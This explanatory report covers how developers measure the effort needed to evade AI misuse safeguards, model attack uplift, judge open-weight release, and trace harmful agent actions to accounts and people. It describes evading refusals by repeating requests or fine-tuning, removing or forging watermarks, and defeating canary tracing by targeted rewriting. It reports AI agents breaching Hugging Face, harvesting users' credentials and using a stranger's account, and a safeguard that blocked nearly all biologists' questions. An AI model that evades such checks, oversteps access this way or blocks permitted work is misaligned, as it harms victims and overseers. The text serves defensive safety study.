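To measure how much effort it takes to evade safeguards, experts write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get them answered, in any order and with any wording, and the developer plots how many each tester gets answered against the time spent evading safeguards. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the developer lets testers keep their accounts but adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned one. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity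 checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

**Estimating the harm.** The developer feeds the results into an "uplift model", which calculates yearly risk as follows:

$$R = a \cdot D \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral averages that chance over people who give up early and people who persist. The developer calculates *R* once without the assistant and once with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

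Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing the attacker down:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker who needs answers to *r* requests and makes *Q* a day takes *r/Q* days with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards add the *E(r)* days it takes to evade them. If the work would take 60 days with an unprotected assistant and evasion adds 120, the attacker needs 180 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then.

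Red teaming supplies only *E*. Tests of the model's capabilities help experts estimate *Q* and the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. Experts use their judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, people's persistence and the chance of success without AI.

The model also simplifies by assuming that attempts are independent and evenly spread over the year, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. It further assumes that attackers ask a safeguarded assistant for the same things, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing conservative inputs.

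The developer sets the maximum acceptable harm in advance and releases the assistant only if the estimated harm is below it.

**Checking after release.** Testers keep looking for weaknesses while the assistant is available, partly by searching the internet for published jailbreaks. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their illustrative inputs, risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still had a lot of work to do.

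### An invented example

In this example, where every figure is invented, 20 people a year attempt a particular kind of attack, and each success causes $1 billion in damage. Fifteen give up after 60 days and five after 180. The developer's limit is $50 million a year in added expected damage.

Without an AI assistant, an attacker has a 0.05% chance of success after 60 days and a 0.5% chance after 180. Multiplying each chance by the number of people gives 0.0325 expected successes a year, or $32.5 million in expected damage. With an unprotected assistant, the chances rise to 1% and 10%, and the expected damage rises to $650 million.

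Now the developer adds safeguards. For every day of useful work, an attacker loses one day to getting past the classifiers and another to replacing banned accounts, so 60 days of effort produce 20 days of progress. In this example, cutting progress to a third cuts the chance of success to a tenth, so the chances fall to 0.1% and 1%. Expected damage falls to $65 million. The assistant adds $32.5 million of that, which is within the limit.

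The table changes one input at a time and keeps the same relationship between time and success.

| Invented scenario | Attempts a year | Days lost per useful day | Expected damage | Added by the assistant | Within the $50 million limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 20 | 2 | $65 million | $32.5 million | Yes |
| Twice as many attempts | 40 | 2 | $130 million | $65 million | No |
| Attackers replace banned accounts instantly | 20 | 1 | $152 million | $120 million | No |
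| Replacing accounts takes two days instead of one | 20 | 3 | $36 million | $3 million | Yes |

Doubling the attempts doubles the added harm, and the developer would exceed the limit at 31 attempts a year. Nobody can count such attempts precisely, so two careful experts could easily disagree about whether there are that many.

The time lost to bans matters even more. Losing one day less raises the added harm from $32.5 million to $120 million, and losing one day more lowers it to $3 million. The effect is this large because the chance of success in the example rises steeply with time, and it would be smaller if the rise were more gradual.

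A developer can measure the time lost to bans by testing how quickly people get new accounts, but it has no comparable test for the number of attempts.

### How far to trust the estimate

Red teams may not behave like real attackers. Employees who own shares in the company have a reason not to delay a release, and contractors on a flat wage may get bored. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for successful attacks, bar them from holding equity and drop those who perform much worse than the rest. They would also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders only when they succeed. Poireault reported that Anthropic opened one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the Amazon episode.

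Skilled, well-paid testers probably outperform a novice working alone, so the estimate should be cautious for novices. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but a safety case about people with less than $30,000 doesn't cover those actors. A developer would need a second safety case for them, with a much stronger red team.

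Uplift is harder to measure than evasion. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This is solid evidence that the models help with one step, but modelling uplift requires knowing the chance of completing the whole attack, which nobody can safely test.

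Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, has a similar gap. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance.

Developers can respond to this uncertainty by assuming the worst plausible values. But Clymer and colleagues, who call their own model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, warn that too much caution produces false alarms and burdens companies needlessly. It also burdens users. When Fable 5 launched, nearly all of biologists' questions were blocked.

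Several layers of safeguards also give less protection than they seem to if they miss the same attacks. If two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks, only 0.25% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 5% do when both miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, and worked better together. Developers can therefore reduce shared failures by choosing different kinds of safeguard, but they have to measure how often the safeguards miss the same attacks instead of multiplying the miss rates.

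It also matters how independent the evaluators are. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house and hired the outside firms itself. When Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy permitted the individual requests the model had answered. That conclusion may be right, but Anthropic both wrote the policy and ruled on the disputed results.

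Government testers are more independent, but the public learns only part of what they find. Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair and considered them "extraordinarily strong", but that is Anthropic's account of the center's assessment. AISI publishes its own findings but doesn't name the models in its main comparisons, so readers can't use those comparisons to judge a particular company.

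Monitoring after release can correct a mistaken estimate only if harm develops slowly. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for repairs, and Anthropic took about two and a half weeks to repair Fable 5 in June. A month is reasonable when an attacker needs a long time in a laboratory, but someone who obtains a working cyberattack might use it the same day. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem. For slower threats, the developer's last resort is to restrict access, which it can do only while it controls the machines that run the model.

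## What can safeguards achieve when the model's weights are public?

A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently loses the ability to screen requests, compare accounts or ban anyone, and it has no logs to search after an attack. It can fix a weakness in its next model, but it can't recall the copies people already have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

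Once a model's weights are public, the only safeguards left are the knowledge the developer kept out of the model and the refusals it trained in. In AISI's tests of two open-weight models, refusals had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. Someone with the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing.

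### Refusals that resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals last. Some simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers often reported that new defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one update to the weights. Outside red teams found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

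Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences built in, against the same nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched for the most damaging settings. They scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker.

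All 21 models failed, each with a worst score above 0.74. The most effective defence lowered its model's worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But that model got only about 18% on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended version. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), though preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

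Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, with little loss of ability. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove some of the safeguards by accident.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data should be harder to undo than refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter searched each document for terms linked to biological weapons, ran a classifier on any document with at least two, and removed those the classifier flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data.

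The team then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either. Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

This is much better than the results for refusals, but it comes from small models, and the team used questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They also concede that 10,000 steps isn't very many, since someone who can run 100 can probably run more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create. A similar cost would stop the novice with less than $30,000 in Clymer and colleagues' safety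 case, but not a well-funded group.

Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from training data, instead of whole documents, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents reduced the equivalent computing only about 30-fold. The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

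Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. That is encouraging, because a larger model might have been better at working out what had been removed. But the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than any in this experiment, so the trend may not hold for them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested how models perform when the request contains the missing knowledge. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, lists this among the limits of any safeguard applied during training.

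O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. That is convincing when the person needs a fact anyone can look up, but less so when the hard part is understanding several papers or working out why an experiment failed.

The team also tried circuit breaking, further training that disrupts how a model processes harmful topics. This made the models worse at using the supplied abstracts. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the team both fine-tuned the models and gave them the answers.

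Filtering is probably less useful against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which developers want to keep because customers pay for it.

### How much time closed models buy

Even perfect safeguards on every closed model would protect the public only until an open-weight model caught up. Several groups have measured how long that takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, includes estimates for general ability in *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings. In October 2026 it added an estimate for hacking, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For the newest figures, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed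 model first matched the score of today's best open-weight models.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Individual hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Full attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
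| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the US leader | 177 days |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its tests show the gap narrowing. The other estimates use different tests, so they can't be combined with AISI's to show a trend. They may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

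Safeguards on a closed model seem to delay unrestricted access to similar abilities by between three months and a little under a year. AISI calls this delay the "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, they would catch up between August and November, but AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether they would reproduce those jumps.

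By late October, open-weight models could do some of the work that leading closed models block. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

A few months may be enough to update a browser, but many organisations need longer to replace old equipment. None of these estimates covers biology, where the same delay would probably provide less protection because vaccines and treatments take longer to develop.

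### Should a developer withhold the weights?

This question was central to SB 1047 because its final text required reasonable care to prevent critical harm from a model's derivatives as well as from the model itself. A company that keeps its weights private can meet that duty with classifiers, monitoring and bans, but one that publishes them can do little besides filtering, which researchers haven't shown to work on the largest models. A jury might have found open release careless, as Brookings noted, even though the bill didn't prohibit it.

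Supporters of withholding think that is the right result. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), a critic of open release named Papadatos argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Because publication is irreversible, a developer that misjudges the danger can't correct its mistake.

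Defenders of openness reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do. In the previous section's invented example, expected damage was $32.5 million a year without the assistant and $650 million with an unprotected one. If attackers can quickly remove the refusals, the marginal risk of publishing the weights is the full difference of $617.5 million a year, more than twelve times the developer's limit.

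If a rival has already published an equally capable model, expected damage is $650 million whatever the developer does, so the developer's own release adds none.

The argument is weaker if the rival has not yet published but is expected to. If publication is three months away, releasing now adds three months of extra damage, or about $150 million if the harm is spread evenly over the year. Also, if each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, even though the total risk has risen a great deal.

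Marginal risk is the right measure of what a single release changes, but it favours developers that follow over those that lead. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost a month and scored higher on Raschka's index. Withholding Ergo would have denied attackers little, at least in general ability. Withholding the most capable open-weight model would deny them more, so its developer has the strongest reason to wait.

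SB 1047 only partly adopted this way of thinking, through its exemption for publicly available information. But an AI agent that carries out an attack provides more than information, so a developer couldn't have relied on the exemption just because another agent could carry out the same attack.

AISI stresses the risks of open-weight models but also lists substantial benefits. Organisations can run these models privately, adapt them and rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw them. Some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. A rule against publishing weights would also reduce competition by leaving more of the technology with the few companies that can afford to train and serve the largest models.

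Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, a claim Papadatos called overstated. One successful defence doesn't show whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Clymer and colleagues explicitly leave out the argument that open-weight models offset their dangers by making society more resilient, so a regulator using their method would have to estimate that benefit separately.

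Evidence of harm is clearer where many people want to misuse a model. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This shows that people use models that lack safeguards, but we can infer little from this about how often anyone would try to build a biological weapon, because far fewer people want to.

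### Staged release and licence terms

A developer can release a model in stages. It first offers the model through its own service, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts, and publishes the weights later if the evidence is reassuring. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model before releasing the weights, though not necessarily for safety reasons.

Releasing a model in stages, with the weights published last, gives outside testers time to examine it and defenders time to prepare. This works best if the developer decides in advance what evidence would stop the release, since commercial pressure to publish will probably grow. Government testing could inform the decision, but The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary review framework didn't yet appear to cover open-weight models. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, so a staged release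 improves the decision to publish but doesn't make the published model safer.

The developer could also publish a filtered model and keep the dual-use knowledge in a separate database on its own servers, which the model could consult only for trusted users. This adapts a proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, who suggest such a database for closed models. Vetted biologists would still get full help, and everyone else would get a model useful for most other work.

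Licence terms are easier to adopt but much weaker. A licence can forbid dangerous uses or require anyone who modifies the model to keep its safeguards, and early drafts of SB 1047 would have made developers impose "reasonable requirements" of this kind. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 31B and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open-weight models with restricted use, but classes Moonshot's later K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted. A company with customers and assets has reason to obey such terms, but someone planning a mass-casualty attack does not. The developer can also enforce a licence only if it finds out who broke it.

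## How reliably can a harmful action be traced to a model and an account?

To find out who is behind a harmful action, an investigator has to trace it to the AI agent that took it, then to the model the agent runs on, the account that sent requests to that model, and finally a person. Each step needs different evidence, and different parties hold it. In the table, "provider" means the company that runs the model on its servers.

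| Link | Main evidence | Does it need the provider's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Action to agent | The victim's server logs, the agent's own records, receipts from services the agent used | No |
| Agent to model | Statistical patterns in text or code, watermarks, the provider's logs | Not for statistical patterns |
| Model to account | The provider's logs, watermarks that carry an account number | Yes |
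| Account to person | Payment and identity records, which the next section covers | Usually |

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded on its own that an autonomous agent system was responsible. But it didn't know which model was behind the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

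OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how the two companies linked the breach to the agents. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while following up a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

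The link therefore came a week after the intrusion ended, and it depended on OpenAI noticing a problem and calling Hugging Face, a call that a deliberate attacker wouldn't have made.

### Records of what an agent did

The firm that runs an agent usually has the most detailed record of its actions, but the agent's own software often writes that record. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one way to protect it, called a hash chain. The software gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If anyone later edits or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match. Someone with full control of the system could still rebuild the entire chain, so the firm also needs to store the latest hash outside the system, where nobody can overwrite it.

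A hash chain protects only the entries that the software records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's log. A hash chain that the agent's software kept over its own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising, because software can build a hash chain over a false or incomplete log as easily as over an accurate one.

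Zhao therefore wants something other than the agent, such as a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through, to keep a second record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, goes further and has the service that receives an agent's request sign a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log, so the owner needn't trust the agent or its operator. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, recommend giving agents cryptographic identities that other systems can verify. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that it was too early to judge whether agent identities and similar measures would work at scale.

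Even two good records may not show whether an agent took an action. In an example Zhao constructed, a gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. Without a further record, nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

### Recognising the model from its output

Anyone with a sample of text can try to work out which model wrote it without asking the provider. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to distinguish text from five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). They adapted one version of a language model to each family's writing. For a new text, the system compares how well the five versions predict each token, limits how much any one token can count, and picks the family with the best average score.

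On texts of 90 to 220 words, the system was right 99.7% of the time when the test texts resembled its training data. Accuracy was 98.0% on unfamiliar kinds of writing, 84.3% on newer versions of the models, and 74.3% when both the kind of writing and the model version were new. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 74.3% figure is probably the best guide for an investigator, since developers keep releasing new versions and harmful text may look nothing like the training examples.

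The system can also only choose from the model families it was trained on. Ko and colleagues tested a version trained on GPT, Claude and Gemini with texts from other companies' models. It attributed 93.8% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85.2% of those from Kimi-K2.6 to Claude, and 90.6% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. These models may have learned from Claude's or GPT's answers, although resemblance alone doesn't prove it. The system could therefore consistently point an investigator to the wrong company. Longer texts may not solve this. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods on whole books and found that performance fell by as much as 70% on models missing from the methods' training data.

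Code matters more than prose in many cyberattacks. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a system that distinguished between code written by closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy. Those models are old, and the system was trained on AI-written code, so it could be less accurate on newer versions.

Even a perfect method of this kind would identify only the model. Thousands of customers may use the same model, and its style doesn't show which of them sent the request.

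### Watermarks that carry an account number

A provider can mark a model's text as the model writes it. At each step, the provider's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two groups of tokens and nudges the model towards one of them. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce. The provider can also encode an account number by varying the pattern between customers.

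*Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes a method that encodes identifiers of 16 to 24 bits in text and recovers them almost perfectly from 200 tokens. A 24-bit identifier can distinguish about 16.8 million accounts. The method converts each identifier into a longer code and looks for the nearest match in a secret list, so it tolerates some errors. It works less well on very short texts from some instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, because these models often have few plausible choices for the next token, leaving little room for a mark.

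Paraphrasing a text removes much of its watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark by having another model paraphrase the marked texts. Detection fell to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another, while the detector flagged at most 1.1% of innocent paraphrased texts.

A forged watermark could do more damage than a missing one. *Pin It on Anyone* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) shows that someone without the secret key can alter a watermark so that it points to another person's account. *PURA* (2026), which itself proposes a watermark, warns against punishing anyone on the basis of watermark detection alone. That warning seems right even for a watermark with a very low error rate, because error rates measured on ordinary text do not account for deliberate framing.

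The provider must add an account watermark to the model's output and later match it to a customer. *QuantileMark* (2026) treats this reliance on the provider as a privacy benefit, because outsiders can't tell which customer the number in the watermark refers to. Investigators also need enough output to detect a watermark, and a victim may see only network requests. *TRACE* (2026) tries to address this problem by placing the watermark in an agent's sequence of actions. Its experiments on two benchmarks of agent tasks supported the idea but didn't involve real incidents.

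### What providers keep

A provider's logs are the most direct evidence of which account used a model. A full log links each input and output to a time, a session and an account, so attribution doesn't depend on a pattern surviving in the output. The main problem is that the provider may not have kept a full log.

By default, Anthropic doesn't keep the content of requests made through its developer interface, according to *API and data retention*. The Fable and Mythos models are the exception, under the 30-day rule described earlier. If an automated safety system flags a session, Anthropic may keep the content for up to two years, even for customers whose data it otherwise doesn't store. An investigator who arrives after three months may therefore find the session's content only if the system flagged it.

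OpenAI has tried to detect misuse without holding its business customers' conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system, then being tested, that looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. The records can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. This protects confidential work, but an investigator could have to rely on the customer under suspicion for access to the records.

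### Planting a signal for the provider to find

When the logs do exist, someone still has to find the right session among all the others. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account, while the provider sees the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose connecting the two with a "canary", a signal that an authorised party plants in something the agent will read. The procedure has four steps:

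1. The authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants the canary. It can write directly to an agent that answers messages. Otherwise it must predict where the agent will go next and leave the canary there.
2. It notes when the agent read the canary and asks each provider that might be involved to search a short period around that time.
3. Each provider checks the inputs of every session active in that period, without revealing unrelated sessions.
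4. The provider ranks the sessions that match and reviews them. It can then warn or suspend the account, or pass the result on for a legal investigation.

The simplest canary is an exact code, such as an invented case number. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes never reached it, because agents often use software that strips down a web page before the model reads it. When another language model did the stripping, codes in the best positions still got through more than 60% of the time.

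A user who expects to be traced can have software rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which destroys any exact code planted in it. To trace such users, Chocron and colleagues plant a combination of ordinary properties, such as a topic, a tone or the apparent purpose of a web page. The authorised party secretly picks a few properties from a list of about 30, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them. The combination is rarer than any single property. The properties are also part of what the agent needs to understand, so removing them should make the agent worse at its task.

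The team tested this on synthetic conversations, on real web pages and on an agent solving 15 hacking exercises. The table gives results with five planted properties. In "targeted rewriting", the user knows the whole list of properties but not which ones the authorised party picked, and tries to change every listed property that appears.

| Setting | Found without rewriting | After general rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
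|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rephrasing had little effect on searches, except searches of conversations. Targeted rewriting hardly affected searches of web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, but it made most searches of conversations fail. Searches worked much better when nine properties were planted instead of five, and one test with nine still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also made messages about twice as long and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would hamper a scam that depends on such details.

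Hacking agents also solved fewer exercises. They solved 46% on unmarked pages and 39% on pages with six planted properties, and targeted rewriting reduced this to 17%. A user could instead discard every session that might contain a canary, but in the tests this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations and more than 40% of unmarked sessions in the other two settings.

These results are promising for a first test, but the false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones. The team didn't correct for this, so the detector may have done well partly because the marked examples gave it more data.

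### Why the number of sessions matters

A search that is rarely wrong about any one session can still produce mostly wrong matches if it covers enough of them. Suppose a search finds the right session 95% of the time and wrongly matches one session in 100,000. Both figures are invented. If *t* is the chance of finding the right session, *f* the false-match rate and *N* the number of sessions searched, the share of matches that are right is roughly:

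$$\frac{t}{t + fN}$$

| Sessions searched | Expected false matches | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | About 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | About 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | About 90% |

This is why Chocron and colleagues search only a short period. Knowing to within a minute, rather than a day, when the agent read the canary can turn an almost worthless match into a strong lead.

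The actual false-match rates for planted properties are far higher than one in 100,000. With a much stricter setting, the search found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of unmarked ones. Over 10,000 sessions, it would produce about 20 false matches, and only about 4% of matches would be correct. The authorised party could plant a fresh set of properties and keep only sessions that matched both times. If the errors were independent, about 94% of the remaining matches would be correct, but the two searches together would find only 62% of the target sessions. The gain would probably be smaller, because a long conversation with many ordinary properties could match twice by accident.

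Exact codes largely avoid false matches, since a long random code almost never appears by chance. Tracing is therefore most reliable for careless users and hijacked agents, and least reliable for people trying to hide. It is also harder when nobody knows which provider hosted the agent, because asking the other providers can only add false matches.

A match on planted properties is best treated as a reason to open the session's log and compare it with what the victim saw. Chocron and colleagues also want the provider to review a match before anyone acts on it.

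### Where the trace runs out

**Self-hosted models.** When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, there are no provider logs to search. Statistical methods might still identify the model, which would partly satisfy the final attribution clause of SB 1047, but the victim would still have nobody to pursue. Chocron and colleagues' method excludes self-hosted models but covers open-weight models that a company hosts for paying customers, because those requests still pass through an account.

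An agent can use one company's model to plan and another's to write code. Chocron and colleagues cite a case in which one person used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 together to break into several Mexican government bodies. When several providers are involved, each has only part of the record. A canary identifies only a model that read it, which may not be the model that wrote the damaging code. Investigators then have to connect the accounts through timing, shared credentials or other traces, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

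**Resellers.** Many people reach a model through another company's product. The provider's log may then identify only that company, which has to search its own records for the customer. Anthropic lets such companies supply profiles of their end customers, but these contain no prompts or answers. When customers use Fable or Mythos through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment, so an investigator may have to ask that company as well. The trace stops at any company that keeps no usable records.

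**Stolen accounts.** Investigators can identify the right account from logs and still suspect the wrong person. During the Hugging Face incident, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The agents also stored their files in a stranger's account at another company. An investigator who traced those accounts would first have reached people who had exposed a password or key but had no part in the attack. The same problem arises when someone steals the key to a customer's account with an AI provider, even if the provider has checked the customer's passport.

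## How can an account or agent be tied to a real person, and at what cost to privacy?

A provider's log may lead investigators to an account that someone opened with a throwaway email address and a stolen payment card. They can trace the account to a person only if somebody checked the customer's identity and kept a record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding, which means authenticating the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions.

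Identity binding can tie an agent to a real person without making that person's name public. Chan and colleagues compare it to car registration, where anyone can read a licence plate but must go to a registry to identify the driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's user and release it only for legal action, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. Websites might receive only confirmation that a real person is responsible for the agent.

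Certification covers the agent instead of its owner. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how much human oversight it has or how it handles sensitive data. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. It can carry certificates and a link to a verified owner, but an agent can also have an ID and several certificates without anyone knowing who runs it. If an agent splits a harmful job among several sub-agents, an ID could connect them all to the original. Ordinary login tokens can't do this because each one works with a single service.

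These schemes are only as reliable as the organisations doing the checking. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that said it verified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. The sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A firm that sells identity checks could have the same incentive to approve whoever pays.

### Giving an agent its own credentials

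Many people let an agent use their password or run under their account. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online sign-in, warned that this makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from the person's in every audit log. In its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also objects to long-lived access keys. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, so a key is poor evidence of who used it.

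The alternative is to give the agent its own credential showing who authorised it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, includes "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing AI agents. It recommends credentials that cover only certain actions, expire after a set time and can't be passed on by the agent. Other parties could then check who they are dealing with, investigators could trace an agent's actions, and someone could intervene when it malfunctions.

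Suppose a laboratory manager asks an agent to order supplies. A delegated credential could work as follows:

1. **Issue.** The manager signs in to the laboratory's identity system and approves the task. The system issues a credential that names the agent and records that it is acting on the manager's behalf.
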